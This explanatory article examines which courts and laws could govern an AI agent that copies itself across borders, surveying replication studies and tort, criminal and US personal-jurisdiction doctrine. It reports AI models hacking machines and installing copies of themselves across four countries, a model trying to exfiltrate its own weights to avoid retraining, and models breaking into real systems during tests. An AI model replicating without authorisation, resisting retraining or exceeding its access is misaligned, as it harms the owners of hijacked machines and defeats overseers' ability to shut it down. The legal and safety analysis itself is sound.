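# Which jurisdiction governs an AI agent that copies itself across borders

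## What happens when an AI agent copies itself across borders, and has it happened?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. Companies run agents on machines in several countries at once, and in tests agents have copied themselves from a machine in one country to one in another. Legal authority mostly stops at the border. Police work inside their own country, regulators enforce their own government's rules, and courts can hear only disputes with some link to their own country.

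Asking which jurisdiction governs such an agent raises several questions: which courts could hear a dispute over it, which country's law would decide the dispute, which regulators could act, and who could lawfully switch off a copy in another country. The answers may point to different countries. No court has ruled on an agent that moved itself abroad, so lawyers have to reason from the rules for private disputes that involve several countries, disputes over data that cloud companies store abroad, police operations against botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and the agent incidents of 2026.

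### What has to move

An AI agent is built around a trained model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with this file and suitable hardware can run the model. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, passes the model's output to a command line or a browser and feeds the results back. The agent also needs a machine with enough memory to hold the weights.

For an agent to copy itself into another country, its weights, harness and instructions have to reach a machine there, and something has to start the copy. The original stays on the first machine, so unlike a person who crosses a border, the agent is then running in both countries. Neither instance needs the other to keep running.

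Some models are small enough to copy quickly. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents copy a model with 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the file). It takes up about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can carry in roughly a quarter of an hour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some of the biggest commercial models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, about forty times as many, and that models of this size have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down.

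The weights also don't have to come from the machine where the agent started. In a minority of the successful runs that Air and colleagues describe, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public library of models, although nobody had suggested it. If a machine in Finland downloaded the model from a public website, it may be harder to argue that somebody "exported" it from Canada.

Many agents don't hold their model's weights. Their software sends requests over the internet to the developer's data centre, where the model runs. If such an agent installs its software on a machine abroad, the developer can still cut off its access to the model. A full copy has its own weights and runs on a separate machine, so it keeps running even if the developer cuts off access. An agent can also do harm abroad without copying itself there. For example, an agent in Finland can break into a computer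 in Australia over the internet, just as human hackers have broken into computers in other countries for decades.

### Who put the copy there

Most agents that run in several countries are deployed copies, meaning that a person or company chose where they run. For example, a company that serves customers in Europe and Asia might rent machines in both places from a cloud provider. The owner of the machines (the host) agreed to have the copies there, and a contract records who is responsible for what.

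An unauthorised copy is one that the agent placed on a machine without permission from its operator or the machine's owner. The operator is the company or person that set the agent to work, and the developer is the one that trained the model. They are often different parties in different countries. If at least one of them is known, an injured party has someone to sue and a regulator has someone to question, even if neither the operator nor the developer wanted the copy or knew about it.

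The remaining cases are unauthorised copies where nobody can be found behind them. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) without signing a contract that names the machine or the purpose. An operator who does so and then pays for computing under a false name leaves little trace, and each further copy makes the operator harder to find. The developer may be the only party anyone can name, and may have had nothing to do with the use. There is plenty of legal experience with deployed copies, a fair amount with hackers who hide, and none with a program that chooses its own next host without an operator directing it.

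### The Palisade study

Researchers tested the separate abilities that self-replication requires before anyone combined them. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, which tests four abilities an agent would need: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting hold of its weights, installing them on new machines, and staying there for a long time. They judged that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

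Air and colleagues, most of them at Palisade Research, published the first complete run in May 2026. In their basic set-up, two simulated machines shared a closed network. An agent ran on one, and the other hosted a web application with a weakness the researchers had planted. In a single prompt, they told the agent to break in and install a full copy of the model and its harness on the second machine. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered queries by itself. Across more than 1,000 runs, they varied the prompt's wording, the weakness and the model.

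Some of the models were open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and these copied themselves. The others were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers, where the agent can't reach them, so the researchers had these agents install the weights of a Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore showed that it could set up a working model on a machine it had broken into, but it did not copy itself.

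| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 in 124 runs | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 in 31 runs | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 in 59 runs | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 in 36 runs | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 in 43 runs | 16% | 14% |
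| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 in 40 runs | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 in 50 runs | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 in 82 runs | 33% | 15% |

The rates that Air and colleagues report exclude runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but it can raise the rate. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its rate is 33% without the refusals and 15% over all runs. Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% over nine months, and the upward trend remains when refusals are included. Breaking in was easier than replicating. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs where it did not refuse, but got a working copy running in only 19%.

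The researchers then moved from the simulated network to four machines rented from cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B only on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the original prompt and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy to the Indian one. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention, a working instance was running in each country. The researchers ended the test there, though the Indian copy was ready to continue.

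Had this been a real attack, the Indian host would have seen an intrusion from Finland. The Finnish host's records would have led to the United States, and the American host's records to Canada. An investigator would need evidence from three foreign countries to trace the attack to its origin, and would lose the trail if a host hurriedly wiped its machine.

This was one run, though, so it is evidence that such a chain can happen but not of how often it would. The conditions also made the task easier. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have, and login details were accessible in a way that Air and colleagues call rare in practice. The prompt included the target's name. Outside the test, an agent would first have to find machines that it can reach and break into, and that have the costly graphics processors a model of this size needs. The researchers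 think this search is probably the main obstacle. They also had the right to use all four machines, so no copy was unauthorised in the legal sense.

They also told the agent to replicate, so the study measured its ability to do so but not its inclination. The evidence on inclination is mixed. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models have made attempts under conditions that researchers arranged. After training on documents which stated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus tried to exfiltrate its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. In another experiment, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines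 and were under pressure in their task.

Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry less about an out-of-control model than about criminals who use agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. The difference matters a great deal legally, because a criminal who releases a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) intends it to spread and has every reason to hide, while the operator of an agent that copied itself unasked may be easy to find and may not have intended the copying.

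### The Anthropic study

The need for costly hardware keeps the number of possible hosts small. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) examines whether that limit will last. Zhou and Freeman work on the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

In one experiment, which tested only hardware, the team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box could hold Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15. It ran very slowly, at less than half a token (a word or piece of a word) per second. The result complicates the legal picture because a "copy" may be a group of machines that each hold a slice of the model. Those machines could in principle be in different countries, although distance would slow the model further.

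In the other experiment, they simulated a network of eight such devices, put an agent on one, and told it to reach the rest and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones, with success at the set-up task rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations.

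Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small self-replicating agents may become possible soon after. They expect such agents to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling over days, and to be hard to stop because there is no central place to switch them off.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, gives four caveats. The researchers had made the break-in easy, and each new copy would take a day or more. Even a botnet as large as Kimwolf, which infected over two million devices, would have only about the computing power of 40 high-end Nvidia chips. Internet providers would also be able to see the spread, because devices that normally never communicate would be sending each other very large files.

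Gregory Kurtzer, who heads the software company CIQ, went further in remarks that Nolan quotes. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines had no password. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its headline claim. He is right that no small model completed the task, and the forecast rests on a trend line. But his objection about the missing passwords mainly weakens the evidence on breaking in, which Air and colleagues did test, though on easy targets, and it does not undermine the result on the TV boxes.

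If the forecast holds, the typical host will change from a company with a server room to a household with a television. There could be very many such households, in dozens of countries, each with a loss too small to sue over.

### Outside the laboratory

Public reporting through the autumn of 2026 shows no case of an agent copying its own weights onto a stranger's machine outside a test. Scientific American reported on another AI-driven worm, which runs a freely available model on the computers it takes over, but its makers kept it inside an isolated virtual environment.

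Agents have, however, broken into other people's systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told its models that they were working in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the test environment was online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In an earlier incident at OpenAI, a model had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online. The attack on Hugging Face, which regulators have had to deal with, also happened in 2026. Nobody has documented an agent going beyond a break-in and leaving a working copy of itself behind.

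The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no AI agent has ever copied itself across borders. Air and colleagues point out that companies working with AI routinely transfer large models, so an unwanted transfer doesn't stand out. They cite a median of 10 days for companies to notice an intrusion, while their agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy.

### The legal terms

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, things and events. The word can also mean the territory itself, so California is one jurisdiction and Germany another. Lawyers divide the authority into three powers: the power to make rules, sometimes for people abroad; the power of a country's courts to hear and decide cases; and the power to enforce those decisions, for instance by seizing money, arresting someone or switching off a machine.

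A state can have one of these powers without the others. Its parliament may forbid conduct abroad, and its courts may rule against a foreigner who stays abroad, but its police normally can't go there to arrest that person. Enforcement on foreign territory is the most restricted of the three powers and generally requires the other state's consent.

In a private dispute, such as a claim for damages, the forum is the court that hears the case, and the applicable law is the law that court uses to decide it, which may be another country's. For example, a French court that hears a claim over a car crash in Spain may have to decide it under Spanish law. The place of the crash ties the dispute to Spain, and lawyers call such a fact a connecting factor. Other common connecting factors are the place where the damage occurred and the home of one of the parties. The rules that determine the forum and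 the applicable law are called conflict of laws, or private international law. Despite the second name, most of them are national law (or, in Europe, EU law), so two countries can give different answers about the same case. Regulators, by contrast, normally apply only the rules of their own state or union.

### The four-country example

The following case is invented. It borrows its four countries from the Palisade run, and everything else in it is made up.

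A developer in California trains a model. An operator in Germany uses it to run an agent. The agent copies itself without authorisation onto companies' machines in the United States, Canada, Finland and India. The copy in Finland breaks into the computers of a clinic in Australia, and the clinic loses 2 million euros. The company that owns the Finnish machine spends 50,000 euros on repairs.

| Country | What is there |
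|---|---|
| United States | the developer (in California); one unauthorised copy |
| Germany | the operator |
| Canada | one unauthorised copy |
| Finland | the copy that attacks the clinic; a host with 50,000 euros in repair costs |
| India | one unauthorised copy |
| Australia | the clinic, with a loss of 2 million euros; no copy |

The case is named for the number of countries where copies run. Six countries have some tie to it, including the operator's and the clinic's. The largest loss falls in a country where no copy ran, and the Finnish company is both a victim and the owner of the machine the attack came from.

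In a variant of the case, no one can find an operator. The clinic and the Finnish company know who trained the model but not who set it to work.

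## If the agent is not a legal person, who answers for it?

A lawsuit needs a defendant whom a court can summon and who can pay. The defendant is usually a person, which in law includes a company, though courts can sometimes proceed against a thing, such as a ship or an internet domain name. An AI agent is currently neither a human being nor a company, so no one can sue it, and it owns nothing that a successful claimant could collect. The rules on which court hears a case and which law governs it also depend on facts about people, such as where a party lives, so courts can't apply them until someone has worked out who answers for the agent.

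The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which a panel of lawyers and academics published in July 2026, starts from the position that AI has no legal personality, so liability has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. The statement covers unintentional harm. It does not bind courts, but lawyers in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to influence judges. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has raised the idea of legal personality for some AI systems, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. Neither idea has become law.

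### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can hold people responsible for what an agent does without treating the agent as a legal person. They separate an entity's status (whether it has its own rights and duties) from attribution (to whom the law assigns an act).

Gervais and Nay think the law can decide for practical reasons who should bear the consequences of an AI agent's acts, even though the law recognises no mind in the agent and often no human intended the particular thing it did. The law already does this in other cases. Courts have never been able to observe intent directly. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court held a man to the written sale of his farm, although he said he had signed as a joke, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. American courts convict companies, which have no minds, by imputing to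 them what their employees knew and intended. US statutes allow software to make a binding contract without a human reviewing it.

One proposal is for courts to weigh five factors: how far the agent acted on its own initiative, whether it kept pursuing a goal through obstacles, whether its design led people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. The result may differ between areas of law, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

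Gervais and Nay tested whether agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of purpose. In 50 trials, they had an agent build a web server while they sabotaged its environment, for example with missing components and wrong file permissions. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. The negotiation result is more useful here because the dispute over a self-copying agent will usually be about something that nobody asked it to do.

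One objection is that this brings in personhood under another name. Gervais and Nay reply that the agent gains no right to own property or to sue, and that a human or a company is always liable. They compare the law on animals, which holds keepers liable for harm done by animals they know to be dangerous, whatever the animal intended. The reply works as long as there is a keeper. But their approach needs a person to whom a court can attribute the agent's acts, so it can't help a victim who doesn't know who that is.

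### The operator

The operator is the natural first defendant because it chose the task and started the agent. American law makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their work, and Gervais and Nay would extend this rule to AI agents. In their view, an operator takes on more risk by giving an agent a broad mandate, just as an employer does by giving an employee more discretion.

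The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense, so a court would have to extend agency law to cover them. An employer also usually isn't liable for an employee's independent conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's. An AI agent that copied itself to a faster machine to finish its task was arguably still serving the operator's purpose. The operator has a much better argument against liability if the agent copied itself to avoid being shut down.

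Under English law, no one seems to be vicariously liable for an AI's own acts (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). A claimant would have to show that the operator was itself negligent, meaning that it owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a loss it could have foreseen. An operator might breach that duty by giving the agent passwords the task did not require, or by leaving it running for days without checking the logs.

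California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. They may still argue that the AI did not cause the loss, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. Similarly, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

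Both rules therefore depend heavily on foreseeability, and the result may depend on how generally a court describes the act. Since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems, it has been hard to call a break-in by a capable agent unforeseeable. It is easier to say that nobody could foresee an agent installing itself in four countries without being told to, because no such case has been documented. An ordinary business customer could plausibly say that it had never heard of an agent doing this, but a developer that tests its models for this ability could not.

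### The developer

A claimant could sue the developer for negligence or under product liability, which in many countries makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. American courts long treated software as information, not as a product, but that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Gervais and Nay discuss, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss claims over the design of a chatbot on which a 14-year-old had become emotionally dependent before killing himself. That early ruling only let the case proceed, and its facts are very different from those of an agent breaking into a clinic. In England, strict liability mostly applies to AI that is part of a physical product. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that otherwise, if no one is at fault, the loss stays with the victim.

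Liability in negligence depends heavily on whether a person directed the harm. The Taskforce compares the developer with a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will stab people but generally isn't liable when one does, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. A developer is similarly unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances must be for the developer to be liable. When the AI acted autonomously, there is no criminal whose decision could break the chain.

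A developer is therefore better off if a criminal told the agent to spread than if the agent spread unasked, even though the victim's loss is the same. In a dispute over an unauthorised copy, the developer would have good reason to look for a human culprit.

The same reasoning applies to stolen weights. Someone who steals a model and runs it becomes its operator and is liable for whatever they direct it to do. If the victim sued the developer, the developer would argue that the thief's independent decision caused the harm, and the victim would reply that the developer should have guarded the weights better. The developer can't make that argument if the agent copied its own weights out of the developer's systems, because there is no thief to blame.

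### The host

The owner of a machine that an agent has broken into is a victim, but the machine may be the source of the next attack. The owner's liability probably depends on what the owner knew. A company that took ordinary precautions and had no idea an agent was running on its server was not careless. Leaving the copy running is much harder to justify after the agent's next victim has complained to the company.

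In a similar English nuisance case, *Sedleigh-Denfield v. O'Callaghan* (1940), a trespasser had laid a drainpipe on the defendants' land, and it later became blocked and flooded a neighbour's land. The House of Lords held the defendants liable because they knew about the pipe and had not taken simple steps to make it safe. A copy that a stranger's agent installed on someone's computer is rather like the pipe. But nuisance law protects the use of land, not data, so a claimant whose data was stolen or encrypted would probably have to use the case as an analogy in a negligence claim.

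The host's own carelessness can also lower what it recovers. In English law, a court may reduce the damages of a victim who was partly at fault, but that fault never defeats the claim entirely. A company that left a known security hole in its server unpatched for a year can expect the defendant to argue for a reduction.

### Did anyone intend the break-in?

Criminal law is harder to apply, because hacking offences generally require intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the person intends to cause the access and knows it is unauthorised. How far each law reaches abroad is a separate question that matters mostly to the regulators and prosecutors who would enforce it.

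Suppose an operator asks an agent to tidy up a database, and the agent breaks into a stranger's server to do it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a prosecution is conceivable in such a case. Their *AI Gone Rogue* discusses the incident in which OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got online through the test environment's one link to outside software and carried out some 17,000 actions in the attack on Hugging Face. One part of the American statute applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. The lawyers argue that running a very capable model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could be reckless.

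Two US cases bear on this question. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose worm had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused damage the company did not intend.

However, this provision requires the access to be intentional, even if the damage was caused recklessly. Robert Morris wrote his worm to get into other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update. Neither case involved a program that entered a computer its user had never meant it to enter. The defence that the access was unintentional is stronger still in the Anthropic incidents, because the company believed its models were offline.

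If the operator told the agent to hack, prosecutors can argue that the operator intended unauthorised access and the agent merely picked the wrong target. American courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and Gervais and Nay think an operator who refuses to test a risky agent might fall under that rule. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. But the order can't change the wording of the offence, and knowing that something may happen is not the same as intending it.

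On the present wording, an operator whose agent broke in unasked has the better argument, while one who told it to spread has almost none. No court has ruled on either case. Gervais and Nay accept that there is a gap. Rather than finding the AI itself guilty, they suggest offences that punish people for deploying AI in a way that creates an unjustifiable danger, whether or not they wanted the harm.

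The gap also affects private claims. The American statute lets victims sue for losses, but only if someone has violated it, so a victim who can't prove intentional access has to sue for ordinary negligence instead.

### Five copies: one agent or five?

So far the number of agents has not mattered, because every copy can be traced to the same people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use the term "thin" identity for connecting each AI action to a human who can answer for it. They think this won't be enough, because the human may be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find, and even a careful one can't watch everything an agent does. They therefore think the law should also be able to act on AI agents directly, for example by taking away money they need for their goals. That requires knowing which AI did what, which in turn requires "thick" identity, meaning that AI systems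 are sorted into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals.

Copying makes it very difficult to say what counts as one agent. If an agent makes four copies of itself, the five running instances could be one agent or five. Arbel and colleagues would decide by looking at the instances' goals. If all five pursue the same outcome regardless of which one achieves it, then punishing one while the others succeed deters none of them, and the law should treat them as one agent. If each instance aims to be the one that achieves the goal, they are competitors and should count as five. But people can't determine a model's goals from its weights, and instances can behave alike while pursuing different ends. Each instance's instructions and memories also change as it works, so instances that start out identical may diverge.

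Arbel and colleagues avoid having to count AIs by proposing an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A public registry would list its owners, and an AI would need a digital key to act for it, so investigators could trace each act to the company. An AI that controlled an A-corp would have reason to share the key only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might waste the company's money or commit wrongs for which it would have to pay. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and each survivor should then behave like a single agent, however many copies run it. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public.

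Part of this is already possible, since several US states let an AI system operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, as Gervais and Nay point out. But they oppose making the AI a person, partly because this could shift blame away from the humans who control it, and partly because an AI could turn into a different "person". Arbel and colleagues respond to other worries, including that A-corps would help a hostile AI gather resources. They argue that authorities can monitor and confiscate wealth held in a registered company more easily than wealth an AI has hidden.

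A more serious weakness, for unauthorised copies, is that the proposal assumes an AI has to pay for computing power and that sellers will refuse one without a registered company. Arbel and colleagues therefore compare escaped weights to DNA in a test tube, harmless until someone supplies the means to run them. But the agents in the Palisade study ran on machines they had broken into, without buying any computing power. An A-corp would make it easier to find the owner of an agent that follows the rules, but a copy on a hijacked server would not need to show its key. The owners would also have limited liability, so they would normally lose only what they had put into the company, which might be far less than a victim's loss.

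### Whom the clinic could sue

In the four-country example, the clinic in Australia can't sue the copy in Finland that attacked it. It has three realistic defendants.

| Defendant | Possible claim by the clinic | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator in Germany | negligence in setting up or supervising the agent; in some courts, liability like that of an employer | whether the copying and the break-in were foreseeable, or part of the agent's task |
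| Developer in California | negligence; product liability | the model has many uses; a court may not treat it as a product |
| Company in Finland that owns the machine | negligence, if it knew about the copy and left it running | it is a victim itself and may have known nothing |

The clinic has a weak claim against the companies in the United States, Canada and India, because the copies on their machines did nothing to it. The Finnish company could sue the operator and the developer for its 50,000 euros on much the same grounds as the clinic, while defending itself against the clinic's claim for 2 million. A court could reduce the damages of either the clinic or the Finnish company if its own security was poor. A prosecutor could charge the operator with hacking if the operator told the agent to break into other computers, but would struggle to do so otherwise.

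In the variant where the operator is unknown, the clinic can pursue only the developer and the Finnish company. The developer will say that an unknown criminal misused its model, and the clinic will want to show that the agent acted unasked. The best evidence would be the operator's original instructions. In the Palisade run, each copy passed the original instructions to the next, so a record of them might be on the Finnish machine, unless the company erased it when it repaired the damage.

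## Which country's courts can hear the case?

Once the clinic has chosen a defendant, it needs a court with power over that defendant. A court in the defendant's home country nearly always has that power, whatever the dispute is about and wherever it arose. But the clinic would probably prefer to sue in Australia, where its staff and records are. Most arguments about jurisdiction in private disputes are about when a defendant has to answer a claim in another country. Each country makes rules for its own courts, so courts in several countries may have power over the same dispute.

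### Home and contacts in the United States

American lawyers call a court's power over a defendant personal jurisdiction. In *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court let Washington State sue a Missouri shoe company that had salesmen in the state but no office. The Court held that a defendant from elsewhere must have enough contacts with a state to make the suit fair. Courts have since developed two forms of this power.

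General jurisdiction covers any claim, but only where the defendant is at home. A company is normally at home in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Personal Jurisdiction*, courts used to find general jurisdiction wherever a company did significant business, until the Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014). The developer in the four-country example is at home in California, so the clinic can sue it there even though a machine in Finland was used to break into one in Australia. The German operator is not at home in any US state, so US courts don't have general jurisdiction over it.

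A court has specific jurisdiction only if the defendant deliberately made contact with the state, the dispute arises from or relates to that contact, and hearing the case there is reasonable.

In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), an actress who lived in California sued a reporter and an editor in Florida over an article in the National Enquirer. The Supreme Court let her sue in California because they had aimed the story at her there and knew it would hurt her there. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), an officer at Atlanta airport had seized cash from two travellers who lived in Nevada. They could not sue him in Nevada because he had done nothing there, and their ties to the state did not count as his.

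*Ford v. Montana* (2021) arose from car crashes in Montana and Minnesota. Ford had originally sold the cars in other states, and it argued that nothing it did in Montana or Minnesota had caused the accidents. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Ford, holding that the claims related to its business in both states because it advertised and serviced the same models there.

None of these cases involved software, and in *Walden* the Court expressly left questions about "virtual contacts" open. Boyd writes in *Over-the-Air in Personam* that the Court still has not given specific guidance on contacts made through modern technology, so the lower courts have had to work out how to treat them.

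The boldest attempt is the Ninth Circuit's *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), from the federal appeals court that covers California. Briskin, a Californian, bought clothes on his phone from an online shop whose payments Shopify handled. He alleged that Shopify, a Canadian company, had put tracking cookies on his phone without telling him, built a profile of him from the data, and sold it. Shopify replied that it treated all places alike and so had not aimed at California. A three-judge panel agreed that California's courts had no power over the company. Eleven judges then reheard the case, and ten disagreed with the panel. They held that an online platform aims at a state when its contacts there are its "own choice" and not random or accidental, even if it does the same thing in every other state.

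This ruling does not bind courts outside the western states, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, noted in August 2025 that no other federal appeals court had adopted it. In January 2026 the trial judge dismissed Briskin's claims, with permission to try again, because he had not shown that practices he discovered in 2021 were already in place when he bought the clothes in 2019. Goldman, a law teacher, calls the opinion unteachable in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?* and asks whether aiming everywhere differs from aiming nowhere. That is a fair question about Shopify, and it applies even more strongly to an agent that will run on any machine it can break into.

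A similar problem arose when Meta objected to being sued in Vermont over the design of Instagram. Vermont's highest court ruled that a company which seeks out a state's market for its own gain can expect to answer for that business in the state's courts (Insurance Journal, *US Supreme Court Denies Meta's Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, 2026). In May 2026 the US Supreme Court declined, without explanation, to hear Meta's appeal (Fortune, 2026). The refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves the Vermont ruling in place.

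### What Congress could change

The limits above bind state courts, and federal courts usually apply them too. The US Supreme Court's *Fuld et al. v. Palestine Liberation Organization et al.* (2025) concerned an exception. American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank had sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority in New York, and an appeals court threw out their $655.5 million verdict for lack of jurisdiction. Congress then passed a law that treated the two bodies as consenting to such suits if they paid attackers or their families, or carried on certain activities in the United States.

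The Court upheld the law. It reasoned that the usual limits exist partly to stop American states from intruding on each other, which is no reason to restrict the federal government in the same way. Congress could therefore probably pass a law that lets federal courts hear claims against people abroad whose agents break into American computers. Congress has not done so, and the Court said it was not deciding how far Congress can go. The US government had asked for caution, since other countries might respond by forcing Americans to defend cases in their courts.

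Until Congress acts, *Fuld* will help few victims of a self-copying agent. A federal procedural rule, Rule 4(k)(2), may help those with claims under federal law against a foreign defendant whom no single state's courts can reach, because it lets a court count the defendant's contacts with the whole country. A company suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could argue that *Fuld* loosens this test too, although the Supreme Court has not decided that. Early signs for claimants are mixed at best. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has held that the older test still binds the city's local courts, and has upheld the dismissal of racketeering claims between foreign parties over events abroad.

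### Does a place the agent chose count?

Suppose the American company with an unauthorised copy on its server is in Texas and wants the German operator to pay for the clean-up. The operator has no American customers and never mentioned Texas. The agent copied itself to the company's server because the server had a known security hole and a large enough graphics card. The company can sue in Germany, but it can sue in Texas only if the copy's arrival counts as the operator's own contact with the state.

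The company's best argument is that the contact must be the operator's, because in law the agent is only the operator's instrument. In *Walden*, the Supreme Court said that a defendant can enter a state "through an agent, goods, mail, or some other means". The Court had human agents in mind, but software that the operator set running fits easily under "some other means". The Ninth Circuit compared Shopify's cookies to a person who enters a Californian's home by deception to copy private files, and breaking into a server is closer to that than installing a cookie is.

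If the agent's choice of place never counted toward jurisdiction, an operator could avoid every foreign court by leaving that choice to the agent. The court in *Briskin* rejected a similar result, in which a company operating in all fifty states could escape specific jurisdiction in each of them.

The operator will answer that a contact has to be deliberate. In *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), a family bought a car in New York and crashed it in Oklahoma. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue the New York dealer in Oklahoma, although anyone who sells a car knows that it may be driven to another state, because jurisdiction depended on the dealer's own conduct rather than where the buyer took the car. From the operator's side, the agent's choice of a Texan server looks just as accidental, since nobody chose the server for being in Texas.

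*Briskin* helps the operator here because the ruling relied on what Shopify knew. Shopify conceded that it knew the phone's location from its software. The dissenting judge worried about a "travelling cookie", but the majority set that problem aside because Shopify had known that this device was in California. An operator whose agent copied itself overnight may not know that a copy exists, let alone where it is.

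Courts have also been reluctant to base jurisdiction on a server's location. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a ruling from before *Briskin* in which a phone-hacking victim sued foreign defendants who had used Apple's American servers. The judge held that Apple had chosen where to put its servers, and that knowing their location did not mean the defendants had aimed their conduct there. Casemine, a legal database, reads *Carbone v. Kaal* (2025), from a different appeals court, the same way. The Texan company can distinguish these cases because its server was the target of the break-in, not a relay to someone else. The clinic would find that harder if it tried to base jurisdiction on the Finnish copy, or any other copy that merely passed the agent along.

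The comparison with the car is imperfect because the driver in *World-Wide Volkswagen* was a person, and the law treats the decision to go to Oklahoma as hers. An agent's decision belongs to no one unless a court attributes it to somebody. Even if no other person chose Texas, it doesn't follow that the operator did. A court could find the operator careless, and so liable, and still hold that it never aimed at Texas, because negligence depends on what the operator should have foreseen, while a contact has to be something it did on purpose.

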